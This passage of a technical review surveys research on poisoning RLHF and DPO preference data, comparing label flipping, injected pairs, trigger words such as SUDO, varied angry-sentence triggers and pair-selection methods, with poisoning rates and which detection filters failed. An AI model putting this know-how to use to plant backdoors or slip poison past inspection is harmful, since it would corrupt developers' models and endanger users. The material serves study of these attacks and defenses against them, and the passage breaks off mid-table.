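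However, μ depends on the two most similar pushes in the dataset, so a single duplicated pair sets it to 1, and large preference datasets are likely to contain some near-duplicates. The other certificate avoids this problem by using S, the spectral norm of all the pushes together, which measures how strongly they can reinforce each other along one direction. It holds when ‖g‖ − δ > S√K. But in the heater example it rules out only attacks of up to 12 flips, while the attacker needs 50.

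A developer would also need to know which target to test, since g is different for every planted behavior. Calculating g requires the original labels, which a developer who suspects poisoning may not have. So a certificate can show that one attack on a trusted dataset would fail, but it cannot generally rule out poisoning in a suspicious dataset.

### Many pairs and few features make substitution possible

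Kusaka and colleagues start from an attack that already works and ask whether fewer flips could have the same effect. They assume a reward model that multiplies fixed features by a list of weights w. For pair i, let dᵢ be the difference between the two answers' features and pᵢ the probability that the label favors the first answer. The best weights satisfy

sum over pairs of (pᵢ − σ(w · dᵢ)) dᵢ = 0

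The labels enter this equation only through the sum of pᵢdᵢ. That sum has one entry per feature, however many pairs there are. Two sets of labels that give the same sum produce the same reward model.

If a is the set of label probabilities in the existing attack, the cheapest equivalent set q solves this problem:

minimize the sum of |qᵢ − pᵢ|, with the sum of qᵢdᵢ equal to the sum of aᵢdᵢ, and every qᵢ between 0 and 1

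This is a convex program. When changes to the labels are measured this way, it is also a linear program, so standard software can solve it. The problem Yang and colleagues study is much harder because it allows only whole flips. Kusaka and colleagues allow a label to be, say, 30% flipped and then round the solution. If each pair has several labels, the attacker can flip only some of them, so the solution needs less rounding.

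An attacker can flip fewer labels by choosing pairs whose answers differ more. Suppose a reward model has a single feature, caution, and the answers differ by one unit of caution in some pairs and by two in others. Flipping 30 two-unit pairs moves the sum by 60, as much as flipping 60 one-unit pairs. If the model also has a feature for length, the 30 replacements must match the original 60 flips in total length too. Each added feature is another total to match, which is easier when the attacker has more pairs to choose from. When there are at least as many features as pairs, such substitutions are generally impossible.

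Kusaka and colleagues prove that adding features never reduces the minimum number of label changes an attack needs, as long as the features stay fixed and the target remains the same. They also give a lower bound on that minimum. Let c be the list of label changes in the original attack, and let c′ be its projection onto the part that affects the reward model. The minimum is at least the sum of the squared entries of c′ divided by the largest absolute value among them. In simulations, the true minimum lay between this bound and the sum of the absolute values of the entries of c′, which differed by a factor of about 3 to 4.

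The simulations used random features and attacks that flipped 10% of the labels. The method reduced the number of flips once there were roughly five times as many pairs as features. When the starting attack was random flips, this reduction grew linearly with dataset size. It grew more slowly when the starting attack was RLHFPoison, an existing method that already selects which labels to flip. Rounding to whole flips reduced accuracy somewhat, but with enough data the resulting reward model missed the intended change by only about 10%.

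In tests on real language models, Kusaka and colleagues used RLHFPoison to flip 5% of the labels so that the models would write longer answers. They then calculated a substitute attack that flipped fewer labels, and trained models with DPO on both versions of the data.

| Dataset and model | Pairs per feature | Flips saved | Extra length, original attack | Extra length, cheaper attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
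| HH-RLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 52 | 30.4% | 55% | 27% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-2-7b | 39 | 29.8% | 108% | 87% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-2-13b | 31 | 20.0% | 163% | 127% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 24 | 13.4% | 44% | 40% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-2-7b | 18 | 10.6% | 29% | 29% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-2-13b | 14 | 8.2% | 25% | 37% |

The savings rise with the number of pairs per feature in all six cases, as the theory predicts. A third dataset had only 3,056 training pairs, fewer than the 3,072 features of the smallest model, and the method saved nothing there.

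Attacks that flipped fewer labels were sometimes weaker. On HH-RLHF with Phi-3.5-mini, flipping 30% fewer labels halved the effect. The results for the two Llama models on HH-RLHF were noisy, with standard errors of 36 and 55 percentage points for the original attack. Kusaka and colleagues also compared the reduced attack with the full 5% attack, not with a plain RLHFPoison attack that flips equally few labels, so some of the remaining effect might have survived any reduction of that size.

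Optimization reduced the number of flips by less than a third when the target was broad, a general tendency to write more. At best, the attack still needed about 5,600 flips in HH-RLHF, or 3.5% of the pairs. In the heater example, choosing one subject and one direction reduces the number of flips by a factor of 400 compared with random errors. The attacker only needs to recognize a question about heaters, without calculating anything.

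### Adding pairs instead of flipping them

*Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) studies data injection, in which the attacker leaves the existing pairs alone and adds new ones until the model's policy, averaged over all prompts, is within a chosen distance of a target policy.

Flipping a label removes a vote for one answer and adds a vote for the other, while injecting a new pair only adds a vote and leaves the original ones in place. To erase the 150–50 preference about heaters, an attacker would have to flip 50 labels or inject 100 similar pairs that favor the relaxed answer. Reversing the preference to a margin of −1.10 requires three times as many votes for the relaxed answer as for the cautious one. An attacker could do this by flipping 100 labels, but would have to inject 400 pairs to reach 450 votes against 150.

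Being able to write the answers hardly lowers that number. In one of their results, Nika and colleagues give the number of injected pairs as

|w · G| / 0.278

Here w holds the target reward weights, and G is the gradient of the existing data at that target. The constant 0.278 is the maximum of t / (1 + e^t), which is bounded because a pair contributes almost no gradient once the model strongly agrees with it. For the heater subject alone, with a target margin of −1.10 and a pull of 100, the formula gives 395 pairs.

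The existing data's influence is a sum over all its pairs, so it can grow with the dataset. For both RLHF and DPO, Nika and colleagues prove upper bounds on the number of pairs an attacker needs to inject, and these bounds grow in proportion to the number of existing pairs. An upper bound shows that a certain number is enough, so Yang and colleagues overstate the result when they describe it as showing that an attacker needs to inject a number of pairs proportional to the dataset. Nika and colleagues' lower bound for DPO subtracts the size of the existing dataset, so it becomes meaningless when that dataset is large. The theory therefore doesn't rule out a successful attack that injects few pairs into a very large dataset.

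It makes sense for the number of flips needed to grow in proportion to the dataset when the attacker wants to replace the whole policy, because most new honest pairs will oppose the target. For a narrow behavior, the number depends on what the new pairs are about. If the developer doubles the dataset and keeps the same mix of subjects, there will be 400 heater pairs, and erasing the preference will take 100 flips, twice as many as before, so the poisoning rate is still 0.125%. If all the new pairs are about cooking, 50 flips are still enough and the required rate halves. Experiments are needed to tell which case better describes a real model, because the answer depends on how much training on cooking pairs affects advice about heaters.

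### Which assumptions fail in a full-size network

In a full-size network, training changes the features as well as the weights that multiply them. Yang and colleagues show that a flip then changes the DPO gradient by

β (∇ log π(y|x) − ∇ log π(z|x))

Here ∇ is the gradient with respect to all the network's parameters. The formula is exact at every moment, but the vector it gives changes as the model learns.

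An attacker could calculate each label's contribution to the gradient at the intended final parameters and choose flips that cancel the gradient there. Training could then stop at those parameters, but it isn't guaranteed to reach them. The loss of a full-size network can have many stationary points, and the starting model and the order of the data can affect which one training reaches. A small remaining gradient also no longer guarantees that the final model is close to the target.

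RLHF with a separate reward model adds another step between the flipped labels and the language model. If the reward model has fixed features, each flip still changes its gradient by a fixed amount, but without the factor β. The language model is then trained on those rewards with reinforcement learning, where a given reward error can have a large or small effect depending on the algorithm and the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

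Trainable features could either increase or reduce the number of flipped labels an attack needs. A network with billions of adjustable parameters has far more ways to fit each label separately, which could increase the number by removing the redundancy that lets an attacker swap one set of flips for another. But Kusaka and colleagues show that an attack might need far fewer flips if training could change the features in the attacker's favor. In the extreme case, the flips would have to satisfy only one equation instead of one per feature. The researchers consider this too pessimistic as a practical estimate, because many reward models could fit the poisoned labels equally well and training need not find the one the attacker wants. In their own experiments, they chose the flips using the language model's initial features but trained the entire model, and the attack still worked to a degree.

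All three theories also assume that the attacker knows the features and the full set of labels. Nika and colleagues further assume that the attacker can write a pair with almost any desired feature difference. Someone who poisons a public dataset for use with an openly available model could come fairly close to this.

Flipped labels may shift the model's preference as intended without producing the intended answer. The DPO loss rewards the model for raising the probability of the answer labeled as preferred relative to the other recorded answer, but it does not specify what the model should write instead of either. After the heater labels are flipped, the relaxed answer could become more likely relative to the cautious one, while the model's most likely reply is a third answer that no annotator saw.

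## What happened when researchers poisoned reward models and full RLHF training?

Reward models have proved easy to corrupt. In two experiments, changing 0.3% to 0.5% of the preference pairs made a reward model score the wrong answer higher in the cases the attacker targeted. Five attacks carried such errors into the tuned language model, but they needed to change 1% to 5% of the pairs, and three of them altered prompts or answers as well as labels.

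### A trigger that reverses the reward model

In 2023, Rando and Tramèr simulated a dishonest annotator on the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, which has about 42,500 pairs. In a random set of pairs, they added the word SUDO to the end of each prompt and flipped the label, so that the more harmful answer was marked as preferred. They then trained reward models based on the 7 and 13 billion parameter versions of Meta's LLaMA-2 and counted how often each one scored the safer answer higher.

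| Poisoning rate | 7B, no trigger | 7B, trigger | 13B, no trigger | 13B, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73.1% | 73.3% | 76.6% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% (212 pairs) | 74.5% | 42.5% | 75.0% | 45.1% |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% | 75.8% | 42.0% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% | 76.4% | 29.5% |
| 4% | 74.0% | 30.4% | 76.0% | 31.4% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% | 77.0% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% | 75.2% | 28.4% |

These figures come from the paper's appendix. The introduction gives a drop from 75% to 44% at the 0.5% rate, which is about the average across the two model sizes. The main text also lists the 212 pairs as 0.05% in one place, but 212 out of 42,500 is 0.5%.

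Accuracy without the trigger hardly changed at any poisoning rate, so a developer who tested the reward model on ordinary pairs would have had no warning. With the trigger, 212 poisoned pairs pushed accuracy below chance, but far from a complete reversal. A 7B reward model that reversed every ranking when the trigger was present would have an accuracy of 100 − 73.1 = 26.9%. The actual model came close to that only at a poisoning rate of about 5%. At 0.5%, it still scored the safer answer higher on more than two in five triggered prompts.

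Rando and Tramèr also tried selecting which pairs to poison instead of picking them at random. One version used the pairs with the widest gap in harmfulness, and another used only conversations about murder. For the 7B reward model, both methods made the attack weaker at 0.5% poisoning and stronger at 3%. The heater flips added up because they all concerned one subject. Here the trigger already links the flips, which may be why selecting the pairs brought no consistent benefit.

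### Why the tuned model was harder to corrupt

The researchers next used the poisoned reward models to tune language models with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. They compared answers to 224 test prompts with and without the trigger. For both model sizes, the backdoor appeared when 5% of the data was poisoned, or about 2,100 pairs, and grew stronger at 10%. The 5% rate is ten times what it took to push the reward model's accuracy below chance.

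Rando and Tramèr think such a rate is probably impractical. It may be less impractical than it sounds, since HH-RLHF's prolific workers each contributed about 4% of the data on average, so one of them would have come close.

Poisoning only conversations about murder made the attack work at a 3% poisoning rate. The backdoor worked well on that topic but had limited effect on others. Running PPO over the data twice also made the attack work at 3%. Two passes at 3% included more triggered prompts than one pass at 5% but produced a weaker backdoor, so the share of poisoned prompts seems to matter more than their total number.

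Several things probably weaken the attack between the two stages. One is that the poisoned reward model can reward a harmful answer only after the language model has produced one by itself. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, only 212 prompts end in the trigger. If the model responded harmfully to one in 20 of those, a single pass over the data would give it about 11 harmful answers to learn from. At a poisoning rate of 5%, it would get about 106.

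The reward model also gives the attack little help at low poisoning rates. At 0.5%, it still scores the safer answer higher on many triggered prompts, so some of those 11 answers would earn a low score. The other 99.5% of prompts push the same parameters toward harmless answers, and that effect may well carry over to prompts with the trigger.

Longer training could overcome much of this. Under the RLHF objective with β at 0.1, a reward margin of 0.5 in favor of the harmful answer multiplies its odds by about 148 at the optimum. A mildly corrupted reward model would therefore plant a strong backdoor if training reached that optimum. The failures at low rates suggest that training stopped well short of it, and the success of a second pass at 3% is consistent with this.

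Rando and Tramèr instead suggest that RLHF resists poison because it already tolerates a lot of honest disagreement between annotators. That doesn't fit their own results very well, because noisy labels enter training through the reward model, and poisoning corrupted the reward model at lower rates than it did the final policy.

Reinforcement learning also made the backdoor generalize to unfamiliar prompts. After PPO, the trigger unlocked harmful answers to these prompts, but it did not when the researchers only fine-tuned models to imitate the winning answers in the same data, at poisoning rates of 5% and 10%.

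On prompts without the trigger, the poisoned models' average harmlessness scores held steady, but at least one model did not behave normally. In the published samples, the 7B model poisoned at 10% answered nearly all of these prompts with only an ellipsis, which is harmless but which any tester would notice. The unpoisoned models were not much better, often replying only "Sorry, what?", and the researchers call their own RLHF process brittle. They released the poisoned models as a benchmark for defenses.

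### When the attacker also writes the answers

In *Best-of-Venom*, the second stage made the attack stronger. The researchers chose six targets, including Coca-Cola, Pfizer and refugees, and tried to make a model mention each one either favorably or unfavorably. With two datasets, that made 24 settings.

The researchers used Google's PaLM 2 to generate the planted answers. Each resembled the original winning answer but mentioned the target with the desired slant. Some of the injected pairs contained both a favorable and an unfavorable mention, so that the reward model would learn to reward the slant as well as the name. The researchers added 3,500 pairs to the 349,000 in the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, or 1%, and 2,000 to the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, which they give as 4.6%. They also added planted answers to the initial fine-tuning data, where these made up 5.1% for Stanford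 Human Preferences and 2.3% for HH-RLHF.

On HH-RLHF, a clean reward model scored the favorable planted answers above the original winners 30.5% of the time, and a poisoned one did so 95.2% of the time. For unfavorable answers, the rate rose from 13.9% to 80.4%. Accuracy on ordinary pairs stayed at about 72%.

The researchers used best-of-N sampling instead of PPO. The language model, an 11-billion-parameter version of Google's FLAN-T5, generated 32 answers to each prompt, and the researchers trained it on the one the reward model scored highest. They repeated this three times.

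This procedure makes it much easier for a rare behavior to become common. The attack succeeded in every setting where the fine-tuned model already produced the desired mention in more than 5.3% of its answers. At that rate, the chance of at least one such answer among 32 is 1 − 0.947³², or about 82%, and a well-poisoned reward model will usually pick it. If the model produced the mention only 0.1% of the time, the chance would be about 3%. So an attacker who can seed the fine-tuning data avoids much of the difficulty that the SUDO attack had at low rates.

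The researchers counted an attack as successful if the desired mentions increased from round to round and reached at least 10% of prompts, and 18 of the 24 attacks did so. In ten settings, all involving favorable mentions, the rate reached 95% or more. Unfavorable mentions were much harder to produce, and five of the attacks that sought them ended at 3% or less.

The attacks with the highest success rates are also the least realistic, because even casual testing would catch a model that praises Coca-Cola in reply to almost every prompt. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest that an attacker might restrict the mentions to certain prompts, but they did not test this.

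The researchers also tested whether separate data for the two stages would help. They had a clean reward model choose among answers from the poisoned language models. Early on, it rarely chose answers with the planted mention, and it chose them often only after most of the available answers contained one.

This was a simulation, because the researchers did not train the language model on the clean reward model's choices. It may understate the protection in later rounds, since only a poisoned reward model had made the mentions so common. But the clean reward model for the Stanford dataset scored planted answers above the original winners about 65% of the time, so a reward model trained on separate data does not necessarily penalize well-written planted answers.

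### Flipping labels and nothing else

In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) tried to make a model write longer answers, which cost more to produce and often more to buy. They flipped 5% of the harmlessness labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of 330,000 pairs, but left every prompt and answer unchanged. They then tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model with PPO.

Their method, RankPoison, starts with pairs in which the longer answer lost. It keeps those whose two answers get similar scores from a clean reward model, then flips the labels on the pairs that differ most in length. For comparison, the researchers also flipped randomly chosen pairs from the same starting set and, separately, ran RankPoison without the similar-score step.

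| Labels | Average length in tokens (word pieces) | Prompts with a longer answer than the clean model's | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 63.1 | – | 7.4% |
| Random flips | 73.5 | 57.1% | 13.7% |
| RankPoison | 85.6 | 73.1% | 9.9% |
| RankPoison without the similar-score step | 116.1 | 82.4% | 16.7% |

Wang and colleagues included the similar-score step to avoid a noticeable drop in the model's harmlessness. The step also happens to limit the flips to near-ties, where honest annotators disagree most. The table therefore gives a rough estimate of how much that kind of cover weakens the attack, which added 23 tokens of length when limited to near-ties, instead of 53.

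The attack still worked when the researchers removed the 5% of pairs that the reward model fit worst. This filtering lowered the share of longer answers from 73.1% to 65.3%, but also raised the share of harmful answers to 12.0%. At a poisoning rate of 1%, RankPoison no longer had a clear advantage over random flips.

RankPoison can also plant a backdoor. Wang and colleagues used the word "How" as the trigger and flipped labels only on questions that contained it. The poisoned model then gave longer answers than the clean one to 70.2% of "How" questions, with an average increase of 16 tokens. It also gave longer answers to 54.4% of other prompts, with an average increase of 9 tokens, which means much of the effect spread to prompts without the trigger. The reward model's safety accuracy on "How" questions fell from 71.0% to 60.2%, which a developer could detect by testing those questions separately.

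The effect on tone was much larger. When the researchers again flipped 5% of labels, this time to favor answers with more exclamation marks, the share of answers containing one rose from 1.7% to 76.3%. A reward model can learn preferences about length and punctuation from thousands of pairs on any subject, so these results are weak evidence of how many flips it would take to change advice on one subject, where there are far fewer pairs to flip.

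Wang and colleagues also assume that the attacker can search the entire dataset, which they call a worst case. To poison 5% of the data, the attacker would have to flip around 16,000 labels.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) needed far fewer flipped pairs in *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, where they tried to raise or lower the score of a single answer. To promote an answer, they found pairs in which a similar answer had lost and flipped those preferences. To test the reward model, they chose the hardest possible target, the answer that a clean reward model scored lowest in the dataset.

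On a 30,000-pair version of PKU-SafeRLHF, flipping about 90 labels (0.3%) gave the attack a 100% success rate, where success means that the reward model scored the target at least as high as the answers it was compared with. Test accuracy barely changed.

The dataset made this easier because it contains a limited set of prompts and answers, and many answers appear in more than one pair. A few flips can therefore reverse most of the evidence about the target, which Wu and colleagues name as a key reason for the result. The result also comes from a single run, because the experiment required so much computing. In their other tests, which did not involve language models, the same family of attacks was often much weaker. On two of three simulated robot tasks, promoting a target worked only a little more than half the time, even with 10% of the labels flipped.

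They then tuned a language model on poisoned rewards, this time with a randomly chosen target. The tuned model chose the target answer 93% of the time at a poisoning rate of 1%, and 99% at 5%, compared with less than 1% without an attack. The SUDO backdoor needed a much higher poisoning rate, but it had to unlock harmful answers to any request, which is a much larger task than making a model favor one existing answer.

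Wu and colleagues tested three defenses on the language data. One removed pairs with unusual internal representations, another removed the pairs that the reward model fit worst, and the third, named ALIBI, added random noise to the labels during training. None had a significant effect, even though the attacker had flipped only 0.3% of the labels, but ALIBI helped on some of the robot tasks. The second defense probably failed because flips around one target agree with each other, so a reward model can easily learn to fit them.

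*LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025) describes a label-flipping attack closer to the heater example. The attacker is the platform on which the developer trains the model. It searches the preference data for pairs on a chosen topic and reverses some or all of their labels, so the reward model learns the wrong preferences for that topic. The platform has access to every pair and can change labels after the developer has finished checking the data.

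### Triggers that work in other words

Hardly anyone types SUDO, so it is a poor trigger for an attacker who wants other people to activate the backdoor. *GREAT* (Dutta, Xu and colleagues, 2025) instead presents a backdoor designed to activate whenever someone makes a violent request in anger, however they word it.

GPT-4.1 wrote 4,700 angry sentences for training and another 560 for testing. The attack clusters the training sentences by similarity and takes the most typical one from each cluster. It adds these to violent prompts from HH-RLHF and flips the labels so that the harmful answer is marked as preferred. Using sentences from many clusters should teach the model to respond to anger in general instead of memorizing one phrase.

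Most of the experiments used DPO, but Dutta and colleagues also tested two small models with a reward model and PPO. The last two columns below show how often the models gave harmful answers to violent requests with angry sentences from the test set, after poisoning with SUDO and after poisoning with GREAT.

| Model | Poisoning rate | GREAT: normal inputs | SUDO: unseen angry sentences | GREAT: unseen angry sentences |
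|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 1% | 22.0% | 42.0% | 57.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1% | 22.1% | 43.7% | 65.5% |
| Gemma-2B | 10% | 24.3% | 46.3% | 69.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 10% | 22.3% | 49.4% | 75.4% |

The models poisoned with SUDO had never learned to connect anger with harmful answers, yet they gave harmful answers to more than 40% of these requests, so they are the better baseline. Compared with them, training on varied angry sentences added 15 to 22 percentage points at a poisoning rate of 1%, and 23 to 26 points at 10%. The effect is real but much smaller than the figures of 57% and 65% suggest. The poisoning is also not very well hidden in a model that gives harmful answers to a fifth of normal inputs.

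At a poisoning rate of 1%, the SUDO-poisoned models gave harmful answers to about 62% of violent requests that contained the word SUDO. This seems to contradict Rando and Tramèr, who needed 5%, but several differences could explain the gap. Dutta and colleagues poisoned only violent prompts, and narrowing the topic had already lowered the threshold to 3% in the earlier work. Their models were smaller and newer, and they counted answers that GPT-4.1 judged harmful instead of looking for a drop in average reward. They also tuned their training settings on the SUDO attack, which may have favored it. So the 5% figure probably reflects one training setup rather than a general threshold for RLHF.

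The angry sentences are harder to spot than SUDO. Perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model, rose by 2.7% when the researchers added an angry sentence to a prompt and by 59% when they added SUDO. Dutta and colleagues also tested six existing defenses on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained with DPO at a poisoning rate of 10%. The attack's success rate on unseen angry sentences was 75.8% without a defense, and five of the defenses only lowered it to between 70.5% and 75.2%. The sixth, which merges the weights of different models, lowered it to 53.2%.

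### What an inspector could see

| Experiment | What the attacker changed | Planted behavior | Poisoning rate that changed the tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr | Prompts and labels | Harmful answers to any request | 5%, or 3% for one topic |
| *Best-of-Venom* | Added whole pairs | Praise or criticism of a target | 1% to 4.6%, plus fine-tuning data |
| Wang and colleagues | Labels | Longer answers, exclamation marks | 5% |
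| Wu and colleagues | Labels | One particular answer | 1% |
| Dutta and colleagues | Prompts and labels | Harmful answers to angry, violent requests | 1% |

The angry sentences don't contain the odd word that exposes the SUDO pairs, but the label still favors the more harmful answer. If the other answer is a plain refusal, few honest annotators would prefer the harmful one, so natural wording in the prompt doesn't make the label look like normal disagreement.

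The *Best-of-Venom* labels are easier to defend, since the winning answers read well. Repetition gives them away, because thousands of new pairs all mention the same company or group, often in reply to unrelated questions. Someone who reads ten of them might not notice, but counting the names in the winning answers could reveal the pattern.

Only the two attacks that change nothing but labels leave no trace in the text. How well honest disagreement hides them depends on which labels they flip. RankPoison flips pairs that are close to tied, so each flip could pass for an ordinary judgment, although all of them favor the longer answer. Wu and colleagues argue that manual screening can't reliably catch their flips either, because any of them might reflect an unusual preference. That argument is less convincing when the target is the worst answer in the dataset, because many of the flips would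 then fall on pairs where one answer is clearly better, and a second annotator would probably disagree with the label.

None of these five experiments planted harmful advice on a single subject in a fully tuned model by flipping labels alone. The attacks that produced harmful answers rewrote prompts, and those that left the text unchanged altered length, punctuation or the ranking of one answer. The models were also small, with at most 13 billion parameters. Rando and Tramèr saw no difference in robustness between models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, but that range is too narrow to predict how a much larger model would respond.

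## Is DPO easier to poison than RLHF with a reward model?

DPO is probably easier to poison at low poisoning rates, but the best-known comparison exaggerates the difference because it compares DPO on carefully selected poisoned pairs with RLHF on mostly random ones. The language model and the planted behavior seem to matter at least as much as the training method.

### Where the figure of 0.5% comes from

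*Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty et al., 2025) reports that poisoning 0.5% of the pairs is enough to plant a backdoor through DPO, compared with 4% to 5% in earlier work on RLHF. The dataset is the same one Rando and Tramèr used, so 0.5% is again 212 pairs. The poison is also the same kind, a trigger at the end of the prompt and a flipped label.

They changed which pairs they poisoned. They first trained a model with DPO on the clean data and ranked all the pairs by the margin this model gave them. Then they poisoned the pairs with the largest margins, which the clean model had learned most firmly.

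The case of log-linear policies suggests why this works. A pair's margin is then β(θ − θ₀) · d, so a large margin means that the feature difference d points strongly in the direction in which training moved the weights. Flipping the label pushes the weights back in the opposite direction. This reasoning holds only roughly for a full-size network.

To measure the effect, Pathmanathan and colleagues had GPT-4 rate answers to 200 test prompts from 1 (declines the request) to 5 (fully carries out a harmful request). These are the average ratings for Llama 2 7B with the trigger present:

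| Poisoning rate | Random pairs, 2 passes | Selected pairs, 2 passes | Random pairs, 5 passes | Selected pairs, 5 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.99 | 1.79 | 2.30 | 2.28 |
| 0.5% | 1.99 | 2.09 | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 1.98 | 2.50 | 2.20 | 3.46 |
| 4% | 2.45 | 4.18 | 3.43 | 4.24 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 3.98 | 2.93 | 4.32 |

After five passes over the data, selected pairs at 0.5% did about as much damage as random pairs at 4%, but much less than selected pairs at 4%, which brought the average score to 4.24. A score of 3 means the model engages with the request without proper caution, and a 4 means the answer contains prohibited content. An average of 3.42 does not show how many answers were seriously harmful, so it cannot be compared with an attack success rate.

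The result also depends on long training. After two passes, selected pairs at a 0.5% poisoning rate raised the rating only 0.1 more than random pairs did. The ratings are noisy too, since random poisoning scored lower at 5% than at 4% after five passes.

*Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025), a longer version of the same work, also gives results for Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B. For these two models, it measures how far the score from a reward model trained on clean data falls when the trigger is present. A bigger drop means a stronger backdoor.

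| Model, after 5 passes | Random pairs, 4% | Selected pairs, 0.5% | Selected pairs, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3.02 | 2.46 | 2.95 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.01 | 1.62 | 4.57 |
| Gemma 7B | 5.25 | 2.49 | 5.00 |

By this measure, poisoning a selected 0.5% of pairs had less effect than poisoning a random 4% on all three models, and only about half the effect on Mistral and Gemma. Poisoning a selected 1% roughly matched or beat the random attack. Selection therefore reduced the amount of poisoned data needed about fourfold on these models. The eightfold reduction appears only in GPT-4's ratings of Llama 2.

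### What selection costs the attacker

To rank the pairs, an attacker needs the whole clean dataset and a model trained on it. Someone who edits a public dataset could have both, but a hired annotator would not.

The ranking also depends on the model. Among the top 0.5% of pairs, Pathmanathan and colleagues found a 22% overlap between Mistral and Gemma, and almost none between Llama 2 and either of them. Two random selections of that size would overlap by about 0.5%, so an attacker who has to guess whether the developer will train Mistral or Gemma still gains something. But Pathmanathan and colleagues did not test whether pairs selected with one model would poison another.

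Selection probably also costs the attacker some cover, because the pairs with the largest margins tend to be clear cases instead of near-ties.

Simple statistical filters still failed to find most of the poison. Pathmanathan and colleagues tested three types of anomaly detection, all of which came from work on image classifiers, with 5% of the pairs poisoned:

- Spectral filtering finds the direction in which the model's internal representations vary most and removes the pairs furthest along it. The poisoned pairs did not stand out in that direction.
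- Gradient clustering groups pairs by the training step each one would cause and drops small, isolated groups. The few groups that consisted mainly of poison had one to five pairs each, so removing them would have made little difference.
- Loss filtering removes the pairs that the model fits worst. This missed most of the poison, however the attacker had chosen it.

Reversing the loss filter worked better. Removing the 10% of pairs that the model fit *best* caught about 60% of the selected poison, probably because a model that has learned the trigger fits those pairs very well. However, this would leave about 850 poisoned pairs, or 2.2% of the remaining data, and selected pairs at 1% were enough for a strong backdoor in Mistral. The reversed filter also failed against random poison.

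### Comparing the two methods on random pairs

A fair comparison would use the same poisoned pairs for both methods. Pathmanathan and colleagues did this only for randomly chosen pairs, with 10% of the data poisoned, and found that DPO and PPO performed similarly. They conclude that DPO is no more vulnerable than PPO to random poisoning, and that its weakness is to attacks that select which pairs to poison.

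Neither conclusion is secure. The backdoor works well under both methods at 10%, so the test could easily miss a difference at 1% or 2%. They also report no PPO run with their selected pairs. For PPO, they rely on Rando and Tramèr, who selected pairs by a different rule and got mixed results.

*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested lower rates and found a large difference. The experiments also used random pairs from the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, with an ordinary-sounding sentence as the trigger. Poisoning 1.5% of the DPO pairs made the model comply with 92.8% of harmful requests that contained the trigger, and poisoning 2% raised this to 100%. When they poisoned 5% of the pairs used to train a reward model and then ran PPO, the attack success rate stayed near zero.

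This is the best evidence that DPO is easier to poison, but uncertainty about which model produced the PPO results weakens it. Sanderson and colleagues attribute both sets of results to Qwen3 1.7B, the smallest of their four models. But they also say that model entirely resists an attack that succeeds in the PPO results, so those results may come from a larger model.

The near-zero rate at 5% does not hold in every RLHF study. Rando and Tramèr's backdoor appeared with 5% of the data poisoned, and Dutta and colleagues planted one at 1% by poisoning only violent requests.

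### Why DPO might be more exposed

In theory, DPO and RLHF should be equally vulnerable to poisoning. Rafailov and colleagues derived the DPO loss from the RLHF objective, so both methods produce the same model given the same data, the same β and unlimited training. Any difference in vulnerability has to come from how real training departs from this ideal case.

The most likely cause is that RLHF has an extra stage in which the language model has to produce the harmful answers itself. Under DPO, the harmful answer is in the preference pair, and training raises its probability relative to the safe answer even if the model would hardly ever have produced it.

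Sanderson and colleagues' other experiments fit this explanation. They also poisoned the fine-tuning data that the model learns from before preference tuning. Poisoning 90 (2%) of the 4,500 examples that taught the model to refuse was enough to create a strong backdoor. DPO or PPO on clean data then reduced the backdoor's success rate to near zero. But when 5% of the reward model's data was also poisoned, the backdoor survived PPO in the larger models. The poisoned fine-tuning examples presumably made the model write harmful answers when it saw the trigger, and the poisoned reward model then rewarded those answers.

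Under DPO, poisoning the fine-tuning data helped but was not necessary. Poisoning 0.5% of the refusal examples and 1% of the preference pairs gave a success rate of 100%. This combined attack needed about 450 poisoned items, while poisoning 1.5% of the DPO data alone needed about 640. Sanderson and colleagues compare the two attacks as if they used the same number of poisoned items, but the percentages refer to datasets of very different sizes, so adding poison to the fine-tuning data helped more than their comparison implies.

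They also trained a model with fine-tuning, then DPO, then PPO. A clean DPO stage largely removed a backdoor planted during fine-tuning, and PPO with a poisoned reward model did not bring it back. A backdoor planted during DPO was more durable and survived PPO with a poisoned reward model. A developer who tests each stage separately could therefore miss a weakness that appears only when two stages are poisoned.

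β is a weaker explanation. Pathmanathan and colleagues found, as expected, that a smaller β made the backdoor stronger in Llama 2 at poisoning rates of 4% and 5%. But RLHF has the same parameter, so β could make DPO more exposed only if developers chose smaller values for DPO, or if PPO training usually stopped before β mattered.

### A model can learn the preference without showing the behavior

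In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) found a case where DPO did not reliably turn poisoned preferences into behavior, so the extra stage in RLHF does not fully explain the difference between the two methods. The paper mainly studies poisoned training data that also raises a model's benchmark score, which gives developers a reason to use it. Most of the experiments use ordinary fine-tuning, but some test DPO.

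The attack was meant to make models speak negatively about artificial intelligence whenever the subject came up. In each poisoned pair, the winning answer criticized AI, and the losing answer gave similar information without the criticism. These pairs made up 10% of the data.

| Measure | Pythia-2.8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned pairs where the critical answer was more likely, before DPO | 6.5% | 1.3% |
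| The same, after DPO | 98.7% | 99.6% |
| New AI prompts with a negative answer, before DPO | 1% | 1% |
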